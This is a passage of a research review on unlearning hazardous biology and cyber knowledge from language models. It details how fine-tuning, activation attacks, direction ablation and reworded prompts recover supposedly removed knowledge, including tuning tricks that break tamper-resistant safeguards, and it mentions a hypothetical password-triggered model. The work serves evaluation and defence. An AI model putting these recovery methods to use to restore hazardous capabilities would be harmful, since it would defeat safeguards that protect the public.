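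That trust depends on it being hard to make a model resist fine-tuning. Roger describes a hypothetical model that gives hazardous information only when the prompt contains a secret password. If its developers could also make it resist fine-tuning, RTT would not recover the information, although it would clearly still be in the weights. Roger doubts that any such defense could hold against an attacker with full access and reasonable resources.

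## 2025: eight unlearning methods under probes, activation changes and fine-tuning

Roger based his trust in fine-tuning on experiments with only a few unlearning methods. In 2025, two groups tested the same eight methods. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, altered the models' activations and weights but trained no probes. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, reworded the questions and trained linear probes without altering the models. Both groups used the WMDP biology questions, and Jang's group worked partly with models that Che's group had released, but they reached opposite conclusions about RMU.

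### The eight methods

All eight methods train a model on a forget set and a retain set. They differ in what they do with the forget set.

- *GradDiff* (gradient difference) makes the model predict the forget set worse, while ordinary training on the retain set continues.
- *RMU* pushes the activations on hazardous text toward a long random vector.
- *RMU+LAT* adds latent adversarial training. While RMU runs on the forget set, the trainer also disturbs the model's activations in the way most likely to undo the unlearning, so that the model learns to withstand it.
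- *RepNoise* (representation noising) makes the activations on harmful text resemble random noise.
- *ELM* (Erasure of Language Memory) trains the model to write about the subject as someone who knew nothing about it would, much as Eldan and Russinovich did with Harry Potter.
- *RR* (representation rerouting) is the extension of RMU better known as circuit breaking. It turns the activations on hazardous topics until they are at right angles to the original ones.
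- *TAR* (Tamper Attack Resistance) simulates short fine-tuning attacks during training and teaches the model to withstand them.
- *PB&J* (PullBack & proJect) looks for directions in the activations whose removal does the most harm on the forget set and the least on other text, and then removes them. It is direction ablation used to hide knowledge.

### What the attacks recovered

Che and colleagues applied each method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model. They trained on 1,600 passages from the WMDP biology forget set, with up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages as the retain set, and saved a copy of the model at eight evenly spaced points during training. This gave them 64 models, and they added a TAR model that its developers had already published, for a total of 65.

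To choose the best copy for each method, they calculated an *unlearning score*:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP accuracy − 25%)

A model whose WMDP accuracy falls to chance and that loses no general ability scores 1, and the original model scores 0. General ability is a weighted average of two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and AGIEval, and MT-Bench, which grades long written answers. MT-Bench counts for half because it is the only one that tests whether a model can still write. With RMU, for example, WMDP accuracy fell by 44 points and general ability by 6, so the score is (44 − 6) ÷ 45, or 0.84.

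They then tried eleven attacks on every model. Five change only the prompt. The other six, which they call *tampering attacks*, alter the model itself. Two of these disturb its activations, one prunes its weights and three fine-tune it. Each prompt or activation attack had to use the same text or disturbance for every question, so it couldn't steer the model toward the right letter on each question separately.

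The table gives percent accuracy on the biology questions for the best copy from each method. The recovered share is for the best tampering attack.

| Method | Unlearning score | Unlearned | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.00 | 70 | 75 | 71 | – |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70% |
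| RMU+LAT | 0.73 | 32 | 39 | 64 | 84% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29 | 30 | 65 | 88% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24 | 38 | 71 | 102% |
| RR | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31 | 32 | 64 | 85% |

Attacks recovered more than 90% of the knowledge removed by RR and ELM, the two methods with the best unlearning scores. A developer who looked only at accuracy and general ability would have picked one of them.

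GradDiff and TAR have low scores because they ruined the model's writing. On MT-Bench, which scores from 1 to 10, the GradDiff model got 1.3 and the TAR model 1.2. The GradDiff model could barely produce a sentence but still returned to 67% on the biology questions, so heavy damage to a model doesn't show that its knowledge is gone. TAR did resist fine-tuning, but Che and colleagues give it little credit for that because the model was already so poor.

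Attacks recovered less knowledge from RMU than from the other five methods that left the model able to write. In Łucki and colleagues' experiments on Zephyr, they had recovered the most from RMU. Che and colleagues used a different base model, a target vector of length 20 instead of 6.5, and far less weight on the retain loss. They also didn't try direction ablation, which had recovered everything from the Zephyr version. Any of these differences might explain the change, and the data can't separate them. How hard a method is to reverse evidently depends on its settings and the attacks tested, so a ranking from one study may not hold in another.

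Latent adversarial training, which was supposed to make the unlearning more robust, didn't help against these attacks either. RMU+LAT ended at 64% and plain RMU at 57%.

### How little training was enough

Che and colleagues ran nine fine-tuning attacks on each model. Four updated all the weights and four used LoRA, with text from either the forget set or the biology retain set. The ninth used LoRA on WikiText. They write that every attack stayed within 16 training steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes four runs with 400 examples and 25 or 50 steps. Some of the best results in the table may therefore come from attacks that exceeded those limits.

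The shortest attack, a single training step on 64 passages from the biology retain set, doesn't have this problem. It raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

That is hard to explain as learning, even without a control model that had never learned the biology. Feng and colleagues' objection applies more strongly to the runs on the forget set. A further, weaker check is that no tampering attack improved the original Llama's accuracy by more than about a point, so the attacks don't seem to make a model much better at multiple-choice biology in general.

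### Disturbed activations and fine-tuning

The two activation attacks work somewhat like a prompt. Every WMDP question follows a fixed instruction telling the model to expect multiple-choice questions about biology. For each attack, Che and colleagues trained a small disturbance, limited in length, and added it to the activations on the words of that instruction. One attack acts on the *embeddings*, the vectors that represent the words before the first layer, and the other acts at layer 5. They trained the disturbances on 64 WMDP questions, which they left out of the test.

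Fine-tuning recovered more and took less computation. Training a disturbance took 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model, while Che and colleagues count between 1 and 16 of each for fine-tuning. The GCG prompt search took at least 5,120 forward passes.

For 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. Those five were all public methods, so researchers affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also ran an attack that they did not disclose to the colleagues who had prepared the models. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this private attack on 60 of the 65 models.

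Fine-tuning usually gives a cautious estimate of what a prompt could bring out, so it is useful even to a company that never releases its weights. It isn't a guaranteed upper limit, because there were five exceptions. The estimate may also not hold beyond WMDP. When the researchers replaced WMDP with the institute's own biology evaluation, success at tampering on WMDP predicted little about the models' results.

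The activation attacks behaved more like the prompts, and tended to work well on the same models. To look for such patterns across all eleven attacks, Che and colleagues made a table of how much each attack had raised the accuracy of each of the 65 models. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that can be combined to approximate the whole table. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation.

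In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the paper, Casper (2025) takes this as some evidence that different attacks exploit the same mechanisms in a model. The figure is less striking than it looks, because two features of the analysis would produce a high percentage from a few components whatever the mechanisms. First, the researchers centered the columns but didn't put them on a common scale, so the fine-tuning attacks, which have the largest and most variable gains, dominate the analysis. Second, the 65 models aren't independent, since eight copies from one training run have much in common.

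The first component separates LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology text from all the other attacks, including the two activation attacks. A separate analysis grouped the attacks by how similarly they ranked the models. It put pruning and fine-tuning on WikiText with the simpler prompt attacks, even though both change the model's weights. So whether an attack changes the weights matters less than one might expect. The WikiText result fits the earlier finding by Dang and colleagues that training on Wikipedia text only partly restores unlearned biology.

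These data don't show that fine-tuning is more sensitive than activation changes in general. A small disturbance to the opening instruction probably leaves most of RMU's junk in place, because the edited layers add it when they process the hazardous question. Direction ablation acts on every word at every layer, and in Zephyr it recovered as much biology knowledge from RMU as fine-tuning did.

Casper goes further in the talk, arguing that fine-tuning is empirically at least as good as any other way of bringing out a model's harmful capability, even when an unknown trigger hides it. The comparison with prompts supports this well. The best evidence comparing fine-tuning with direction ablation is still the Zephyr experiments, in which neither was clearly better.

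### Probes that depend on the prompt

Jang and colleagues first tested the models using only prompts. They rewrote the biology questions in many ways, for example as a conversation, as a poem, in another language or without technical terms. In some versions, they added irrelevant text before the question. They recorded what each model wrote and its forced-choice accuracy.

The researchers also trained linear probes at each layer of three versions of Zephyr-7B: the original model, the published RMU version and an ELM version. The probes were trained to predict the correct answer, once with the plain questions and once with irrelevant text before the questions.

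In the RMU model, the probes found nothing meaningful with either prompt. This repeats Li and colleagues' result on the same model.

The probes failed to find the answers in the ELM model when it was given the plain questions, but found them when the irrelevant text was placed in front. The added text also raised the model's forced-choice accuracy from 30% to 57%, with no change to its weights. The original Zephyr scored 66.5%, so the model recovered 74% of the accuracy it had lost in unlearning.

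The added text contains no biology, so it cannot have supplied the answers. ELM had apparently trained the model to stop retrieving stored knowledge when a question looked a certain way, and the added text changed the question's form enough to prevent that suppression. Jang and colleagues do not establish why this particular text worked, but they suggest that how the model splits it into tokens may disrupt the suppression.

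As with RMU, a probe can't detect an answer that the model hasn't computed, but here a slightly different input was enough to make the same model compute it. A negative probe result therefore applies only to the model with that prompt, and doesn't establish that unlearning worked, which depends on the weights alone.

If the probes failed at every layer of the ELM model on the plain questions, ELM's interference must begin before the answer is formed. This contradicts Jang and colleagues' statement in their discussion that ELM suppresses knowledge at the output without removing it from the model's internal representations. That statement describes the DPO version of Zephyr fairly well, since the logit lens recovered many answers that the model then failed to give. Their conclusion elsewhere in the discussion that most of these methods act on the representations is more plausible.

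In these experiments, the probes succeeded when the model answered forced-choice questions well and failed when its accuracy was close to chance, so they never found answers that forced-choice accuracy had missed. For RMU and ELM, training a probe at every layer revealed no more than scoring the four answer letters did.

### What the RMU model wrote

The RMU model's answers support the view that its computation breaks down. It wrote one of the four letters for only 37% of the plain questions (roughly 470), and its accuracy on those was 39%. On the rest, the most probable of the four letters was correct 25% of the time.

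Jang and colleagues see the 39% as support for Doshi and Stickland's hypothesis that unlearning mainly suppresses knowledge at the output. The 25% counts against this, because it is no better than chance. If the model had worked out an answer and merely failed to put it in the right form, the correct letter should still have come out ahead more often than that. More likely, some questions set off less of the junk than others, so the later layers would work a little better on them, and the model would both keep to the format and get more answers right. This is a guess from the scores, since nobody measured the activations separately for the two groups of questions.

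### The same models in both studies

Jang and colleagues also tried ten rewordings on the Llama models that Che's group had released. This is the closest the two studies come to a direct comparison.

For seven of the eight methods, no rewording raised accuracy by more than four points. In Che and colleagues' tests, tampering raised accuracy by 31 to 42 points for six of those seven, all except TAR. A model's failure to answer reworded questions therefore seems to be very weak evidence that it has lost the knowledge.

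The eighth method, ELM, went from 33% to 55% with a fixed passage of the same kind of irrelevant text that had worked on Zephyr. Che and colleagues' best prompt attack on an ELM model had reached only 38%, even though they used several automated searches. Their comparison of fine-tuning with "the best prompt attack" therefore depends on which prompts they tried. Their conclusion still holds for ELM, since fine-tuning reached 71%, but the gap between the prompt attacks shows why a test that doesn't rely on guessing the right prompt is useful.

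The two studies did not always use the same copy of a model. Jang and colleagues took the last copy from each training run, while Che and colleagues reported the copy with the best unlearning score. The RepNoise model, for instance, scored 59% on MMLU in one study and 37% on a 100-question version in the other, a gap too large for the shorter test alone to explain.

### Two verdicts on RMU

Jang and colleagues list RMU and TAR among the methods that achieve robust unlearning, and write that RMU removes the targeted knowledge. Che and colleagues brought an RMU model from 26% back to 57%. Both findings rest on sound measurements.

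Jang and colleagues trained their probes on Zephyr, while Che and colleagues fine-tuned Llama. Che and colleagues used no probes, so their data cannot rule out that the difference in models explains the conflict. An earlier result counts against this explanation, because Łucki and colleagues had already recovered nearly all of the lost biology knowledge a year before from the same published RMU version of Zephyr that Jang and colleagues probed.

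Jang and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send prompts and see the model's outputs and probabilities. RMU held up against that attacker in their tests, so it is fair to call it "robust" in that sense. The problem is that they also treat the probes as a check on whether the model still contains the knowledge. On the plain questions, the probes gave ELM the same clean result as RMU, and ELM lost it only because one of the prompts happened to get around the suppression. They found no such prompt for RMU, so its clean result stood.

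## 2025 and 2026: models from which fine-tuning recovers little

When fine-tuning on unrelated text restores a model's accuracy, the knowledge must still have been in its weights. A failed attack is harder to interpret because the knowledge may be gone, the attack may have been too weak, or the unlearning may have damaged the model so badly that it can't answer correctly even though the knowledge is still in its weights.

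Che and colleagues ran into this problem with TAR, the method that trains a model against simulated attacks. Only one of their nine fine-tuning attacks raised a TAR model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions by more than 10 points. But TAR had damaged the model's general ability so badly that any of the three explanations could be right.

### How TAR trains against fine-tuning

TAR is the work of Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They wanted a safeguard that would survive an attacker who has the weights and fine-tunes the model for, say, 500 steps. TAR starts with ordinary unlearning, which in the biology model works much like RMU. A second stage then repeats four steps:

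1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for several steps, as an attacker would.
2. Run hazardous text through the attacked copy and compute a *tamper-resistance loss*, which is low if the attack has failed.
3. Work out which change to the copy's weights would lower this loss, and make that change to the original weights instead.
4. Adjust the weights to keep predictions and activations on ordinary text close to what they were before this stage.

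If θ stands for the model's weights, the training minimizes

λ₁ · (average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals.

The third step takes a shortcut by treating the simulated attack as a fixed shift of the weights. This lets TAR use the slope of the loss at the attacked weights in place of the slope at the original ones. An exact calculation would have to trace how every original weight influences every step of the attack. In an invented example, the attack moves a weight from 2.0 to 2.5, where the loss has a slope of 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, TAR lowers the original weight by 0.3, to 1.7.

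The negative of the attacker's own loss, which trains the attacked copy to predict hazardous text as badly as possible, didn't work well as L_TR. The model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, but the loss then stayed low for the rest of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore trained the attacked copy to spread its probability as evenly as possible over the next tokens. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed from beginning to end. The finished models also held up in tests against up to 26 attacks, including kinds that the training had not simulated. Tamirisa and colleagues claim that the models resist hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

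### The same attacks, run again

Some of those tests had failed by chance. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the original attacks on the published TAR biology model, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the original code. The code fed the training texts to the model in the same order every time, so they shuffled the texts and ran each attack five times.

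The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. Those results all fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%. The TAR model scored 28% before the attacks and the original Llama scored 71%, so the best runs recovered at least 74% of the difference. Picking the best of five runs inflates a score slightly, but by far less than 30 points.

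To find out why some runs failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss during the attacks. It jumped in the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large, and they suspect that the resulting updates broke the model. They therefore gradually raised the learning rate over the first 100 steps and then gradually lowered it. The attack then recovered most of the lost accuracy every time, without noticeably more computation. TAR's resistance seems to depend on instability at the start of an attack, even though its designers chose their loss to avoid a defense that works only in the first few steps.

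This probably helps explain the result from Che and colleagues. Their longest fine-tuning attacks had 50 steps, half as many as this warm-up alone.

In the original tests, fine-tuning with LoRA had already largely broken TAR, but the first version of the paper gave this little emphasis. Its main result was an average over 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two bring it to 70%. The average is 28%, which looks like a near-perfect defense, although an attacker needs only one of the two successful attacks.

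These attacks used the forget set, and a run of 1,000 steps with 64 texts each goes through its 6,046 texts about ten times, so the model might have learned some answers from them. Fine-tuning on the biology retain set with the gradual schedule also restored most of the accuracy, which is better evidence that TAR had left the knowledge in place. But this still trained the model on a lot of biology, and Qi and colleagues had no control model to show how much it could have learned from that text.

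An earlier release of the TAR model answered more biology questions correctly when the format changed, even without fine-tuning. It scored 24% in the standard format, 40% with the marker that normally opens a text, and above 45% when the questions were put in the chat template and the score was based on the answers it wrote. The newer release stayed near chance in all these formats.

RepNoise had similar problems. Its developers tested whether fine-tuning would make a chat model answer harmful requests again, but their attack computed its loss on every token, including the padding added to make texts equal in length. Qi and colleagues broke the defense more reliably with a standard training program. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also brought back much of the harmful behavior.

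They recommend that testers repeat an attack with several random seeds and report the result that is worst for the defense, use well-tested training software, and vary the learning rate, schedule, data and number of steps. Anyone who claims that a model has unlearned something should also try other prompt formats and fine-tuning on unrelated data.

### Learning rate, optimizer and data

Experiments that include a model without the knowledge show most clearly how much these choices matter. In August 2026, *Distance Is Not Enough* compared four such versions of Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU's invented authors. One had never trained on the forget set, one had unlearned it with RMU, and one had unlearned it with NPO. The fourth used the paper's own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which zeroes the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

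The score is *extraction strength*, which measures how little of an answer the model must be given to complete the rest word for word. It is 1 if the question alone is enough and close to 0 if the model needs nearly the whole answer. The table shows scores after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget and retain sets together.

| Learning rate | Never trained on the forget set | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
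| No attack | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| 0.00005 | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

A tester who tried only the lowest learning rate would have concluded that RMU had removed the answers. Doubling that rate raised the RMU model's score almost tenfold. At the highest rate, the attack damaged all four models, and RMU again looked nearly as effective as never training on the data.

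The training texts contained the answers, so the first column is needed to tell recovery from new learning. The model that had never seen the forget set reached only 0.103 at the rate that worked best on RMU, so most of RMU's rise to 0.611 must come from knowledge the RMU model had kept.

The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, made as large a difference. All the comparisons used the highest learning rate in the table. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) recovered essentially nothing from any model, and the RMU model stayed at exactly 0.035. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, reached 0.134 on RMU, while Adagrad reached 0.597. SGD usually needs a much higher learning rate than AdamW and Adagrad, which rescale the update for each weight, and the experiment tried only one rate, so the result doesn't show that SGD is useless for such attacks.

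Only the data mixture with the forget and retain sets in their original proportions recovered much. Fine-tuning on the forget set alone recovered little at a learning rate of 0.00001. In the paper's main experiments, however, the same kind of attack raised a different RMU model from 0.056 to 0.420, so even two models unlearned with the same method can need different attacks.

FRP had the lowest score among the unlearned models in every setting where the attack recovered a meaningful amount from any of them. It also reduced general ability: the pruned model scored 0.405 on a combined measure, compared with 0.593 for the model that had never seen the forget set. After the same ten passes of training on the data, the pruned model reached 0.752 and the model that had never seen the forget set reached 0.365, so the pruned model must have kept something that helped it relearn.

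### When the model is broken

Damage to a model can be hard to detect from a single benchmark. The newer TAR model still scored 55% on MMLU, compared with 66% for the original Llama, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%. Qi and colleagues also asked it harmless questions, such as what microbiology is, and it often replied with nonsense. On MT-Bench, it scored 5.3 out of 10 with the beginning-of-text marker and 2.3 without it, while the original Llama scored 6.8 either way. The score of 1.2 that Che and colleagues measured for TAR may therefore be partly due to the format of their prompts.

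In September 2026, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, proposed a way to distinguish resistance from collapse by looking at how unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to its own weights. For each weight i, they compute

F_i = average over texts of (∂L/∂θ_i)²

where L is the model's loss in predicting the text. F_i is large if a small change in that weight would noticeably change the loss. They do this for the original and unlearned models and divide the length of the difference between the two lists of values by the length of the original list. For example, if two weights have sensitivities of 3 and 4 before unlearning and 3 and 3.5 after it, the change is 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10%.

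TRIAGE calculates this change separately for hazardous text, related text that the model should keep, and Wikipedia text. It calls a method a "no-op" if it changes almost nothing on any of the three, and "globally destructive" if the change on Wikipedia text is at least three quarters of the larger of the other two changes. It groups the remaining methods by whether they changed the model more on the hazardous text or on the related text.

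Ataee and Triantafillou then attacked eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each with LoRA on 50 documents from the forget set, using five passes (about 63 steps) and a single learning rate. The table gives percent accuracy for the original model and six of the eleven, before and after the attack. General accuracy is the pre-attack score on the MMLU subjects not closely related to the hazardous ones.

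| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8 | 44.2 | 65.7 |
| RMU | 32.9 → 69.4 | 25.9 → 44.1 | 64.7 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9 → 68.7 | 25.6 → 44.2 | 61.4 |
| NPO | 52.9 → 69.4 | 27.6 → 42.9 | 62.9 |
| DPO | 64.1 → 69.8 | 39.3 → 45.3 | 64.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 → 24.7 | 26.6 → 26.6 | 26.8 |
| Gradient difference | 24.7 → 27.2 | 26.6 → 24.4 | 24.0 |

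Averaged over the two subjects, RMU gained 27 percentage points and its variant Adaptive-RMU gained 30. The last two models gained almost nothing, but they had also fallen to chance on general questions. TRIAGE classes both as globally destructive, so their failure to recover is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

General accuracy scores identify the same models in this experiment. Every model that TRIAGE classified as destructive scored close to 25% on general questions, and every other model scored above 60%. The internal measure might be more useful where a model keeps its multiple-choice scores but loses other abilities, as happened with TAR, but Ataee and Triantafillou did not test TAR.

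They also found that the change in sensitivity on hazardous text correlates with the accuracy that the attack restores. The rank correlation over the eleven models is 0.65 (1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can regain only what it has lost. DPO gained 5.7 points in biology and RMU gained 36.5, but 5.7 points was all that DPO had removed. All five models that had changed on hazardous text without collapsing regained between 97% and 100% of their biology accuracy, so there was almost no difference in resistance for an internal measure to predict. Among these five, DPO also had the largest change in sensitivity and the smallest gain. The correlation comes largely from three no-op methods, which had changed almost nothing and so had almost nothing to regain.

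A collapsed model may still contain the knowledge. Zephyr also collapsed under gradient ascent, scoring 26% on general questions, but the same brief attack restored about 55% of the accuracy it had lost on the hazardous subjects. Che and colleagues' gradient-difference model also recovered despite its collapse. A stronger or better-tuned attack might also restore accuracy in the two Llama models that stayed at chance.

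### When the knowledge was never there

*Deep Ignorance* comes closest so far to a clear example of fine-tuning failing because real hazardous knowledge is absent, because it controlled the models' training data. It trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

To filter the training data, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main part of training. The weaker filter did the same in the main part, but in the final phase it passed the flagged documents to a trained classifier and kept those classified as harmless. A baseline model trained on the unfiltered text scored about 50% on the WMDP biology questions.

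The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the hazardous papers themselves, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They tried both LoRA and updating all the weights. The filtered models still scored low on hazardous biology afterward. The researchers estimate that these models are more than ten times as resistant as models treated with earlier methods, which act after pretraining.

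The experiment also gives good reason to reject the two other explanations for a failed attack, a broken model and a weak attack. The filtered models did as well as the baseline on general benchmarks, so they were not broken. To test the strength of the attack, the researchers also fine-tuned every model on WikiText. This quickly undid circuit breaking, the extension of RMU, which shows that the training could uncover hidden knowledge, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

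The filtered models are the best available reference for a model that truly lacks this kind of knowledge. Unlike retrained TOFU models, which lack only a few invented biographies, they lack most of a real subject, and researchers can test them on the same WMDP questions as unlearned models. They also provide the relearning baseline that Deeb and Roger lacked in their experiments on pretrained facts. If an unlearned model regains its accuracy after a few dozen steps on hazardous papers and a comparable filtered model doesn't after thousands, the papers can't have taught the unlearned model most of the knowledge it shows. The published TAR model regained most of its accuracy within 1,000 steps on general biology, so TAR very probably hadn't removed the knowledge. The comparison is indirect, since the TAR model started from a different and more capable Llama.

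The filtered models are an imperfect reference. A list of terms will miss some hazardous text, and the models can work out some answers from the general biology that remains. They scored at chance when the questions didn't list the options and they had to favor the text of the right answer. With the options listed, they did better than the circuit-breaking models but worse than the baseline. Filtering had removed the facts, but the models could still use hazardous information in the prompt.

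*Deep Ignorance* also tests the models internally with latent-space attacks. Like two of Che and colleagues' attacks, these disturb the activations rather than read an answer from them. The researchers trained the disturbances on 32 questions and applied them at layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and 30. The attacks raised the filtered models' accuracy surprisingly far when the answer options were listed, but didn't work when they weren't. The researchers suspect that the disturbances brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

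If so, an activation attack can make a model seem to have knowledge that it lacks. Che and colleagues scored their models on answer letters, so some of the gains from their activation attacks may have come from such tricks. Linear probes can mislead in the same way, and the filtered models can serve as a control for them too. A probe's accuracy on a filtered model shows how well it can score when the model has very little knowledge of hazardous biology.

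## 2026: repeats of the comparison and what restored scores mean

Two studies in 2026 repeated the comparison of recovery methods that Łucki and colleagues had made on Zephyr. One varied the target vector that RMU pushes activations toward. The other, posted on an online forum by August, tested six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and examined what some of them wrote after their scores were restored. Direction ablation recovered more than fine-tuning from some models and less from others. Many of the restored answers came without supporting reasoning.

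### Changing RMU's target

RMU's random target usually makes a model write gibberish about hazardous topics. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested targets that stand for a concept instead. They trained linear probes to tell two kinds of prompt apart, such as questions with true and false answers, and scaled each probe's weights to length one to get a *concept vector* w. They did this for truthfulness, positive sentiment and refusal, and kept a random vector for comparison.

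If h is the original model's activation on a hazardous text, their first method trains the model to produce

h + c·w

and their second trains it to produce

h − c(h·w)w

With c = 1, the second target would be ordinary direction ablation, built into the weights. But for Zephyr, c is between 40 and 120 for the three concepts, so the component along w grows in size and changes sign. If h·w is 0.2 and c is 50, the component goes from 0.2 to −9.8. Both methods therefore add a long vector to the activations. The vector is the same for every text in the first method, but its length and sign depend on the text in the second.

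The training changed only three early layers, as in RMU, and covered biology and cybersecurity together, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. The chosen concept also affected how the models behaved elsewhere. Zephyr refused 9% of harmless instructions before unlearning and 38% after training with the added refusal vector.

The table gives percent accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original Zephyr scored 63.9%. Fine-tuning used five texts from the biology forget set. The table omits the model made by subtracting along a random vector, because its accuracy barely fell.

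| Method | Add random | Add truth | Add sentiment | Add refusal | Subtract truth | Subtract sentiment | Subtract refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 29.7 | 26.5 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 38.8 | 48.3 |
| Logit lens, last layer | 26.8 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 26.6 | 30.2 | 34.6 | 45.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.0 | 25.3 | 29.1 | 44.8 | 63.8 | 58.1 | 61.5 |
| Direction ablation | 62.8 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 62.5 | 54.4 | 50.7 | 60.6 |
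| Pruning | 57.2 | 56.1 | 49.9 | 47.6 | 54.0 | 51.8 | 53.6 |
| Optimized prompts | 30.1 | 33.1 | 26.3 | 41.4 | 44.4 | 42.4 | 39.0 |

Ablation recovered at least 96% of the lost accuracy in all four models that add a vector. Fine-tuning recovered 87% in the model with the random vector, 49% in the one with the refusal vector, and little or nothing in the other two. In each of the three models that subtract a vector, fine-tuning recovered more than ablation, with a range of 77% to 100% compared with 47% to 79%.

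The training targets may explain this. Adding a fixed vector leaves the original activation in place, and the average difference between the unlearned and original models' activations points in the direction of that vector. When the vector's sign varies from text to text, the differences can partly cancel in the average, which would give a poorer estimate of the direction. Dang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

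Fine-tuning on five texts was also a weak attack. It damaged the model with the added truth vector instead of repairing it, lowering MMLU accuracy from 54.9% to 47.4%. Fine-tuning on more texts from the forget set or the biology retain set fully restored the knowledge, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not.

Dang and colleagues also applied the logit lens at earlier layers, where it can show more than the model's own answer. They found nothing in the models that add a vector, but they found answers in the middle layers of the models that subtract one.

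### Restoring biology with cybersecurity text

The researchers then repeated the attacks with the cybersecurity forget set and measured accuracy on biology. With directions estimated from cybersecurity questions, ablation worked about as well as before, or better, on six of the seven models in the table. The four that add a vector scored between 62.1% and 64.1% on biology, within a point of their scores with the biology directions. This makes sense if they learned to add the same vector for both subjects. The seventh model, with the subtracted sentiment vector, scored 34.2%, lower than with no attack. Its MMLU accuracy also fell, from 49.5% to 36.9%, so the ablation damaged the model.

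Fine-tuning on five cybersecurity texts raised the biology accuracy of the model with the added random vector from 26.8% to 58.1%, a recovered share of 84%. The three models that subtract rose to between 53% and 63%. The other three models that add a vector gained less than five points.

The few passages from GitHub contain no facts about pathogens, so the large gains are good evidence that the biology was still in the weights. The design resembles Deeb and Roger's test, except that the training and test material come from different subjects. The gains also mean that when a developer unlearns several subjects together, an attacker with harmless text from one may be able to restore the rest.

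### Six versions of Llama-3

The forum study used models that other groups had already published. Three of the six unlearning methods are familiar: RMU, NPO and GradDiff. The fourth, IDK-AP, trains a model to say it doesn't know the answers to questions about the forget set, while preserving its answers to other questions. The remaining two are RMU and NPO, each combined with ILU, an addition that should help unlearning survive later fine-tuning.

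The study fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, which are further from biology than the texts most earlier attacks used. The original Llama scored 73.2% on the biology questions. The table shows accuracy before and after each attack, with the recovered share in brackets.

| Model | Direction ablation | Fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 → 53.9 (57%) | 28.1 → 69.5 (92%) |
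| ILU-RMU | 34.3 → 57.9 (61%) | 34.0 → 57.8 (61%) |
| NPO | 26.6 → 56.4 (64%) | 26.8 → 49.3 (48%) |
| IDK-AP | 34.9 → 42.1 (19%) | 35.2 → 40.4 (14%) |
| NPO-ILU | no confirmed recovery | 27.2 → 44.3 (37%) |
| GradDiff | no confirmed recovery | 26.4 → 54.1 (59%) |

Fine-tuning recovered far more from RMU, ablation recovered more from NPO, and the two methods tied on ILU-RMU. A tester using only one method would have underestimated how much knowledge at least one of these models retained.

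Ablation's small lead on IDK-AP means little because the study tried 16 combinations of layer and averaging method and reported the best, as it did for the three models trained with NPO or GradDiff. If ablation had no effect and the 16 scores were independent, the best would still be about 2.4 points too high. That could explain the 1.7-point gap between the two tests, but not the full 7.2-point rise.

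Neither matched nor random control directions produced significant recovery. MMLU accuracy stayed flat under ablation, so the biology gains don't come from a general improvement at multiple-choice tests.

ILU seemed to help against fine-tuning, the attack it was designed for. The share recovered by fine-tuning fell from 92% to 61% for RMU and from 48% to 37% for NPO. Against ablation, ILU-RMU did no better than plain RMU. A developer who has trained a model to withstand fine-tuning should therefore test it with other attacks too.

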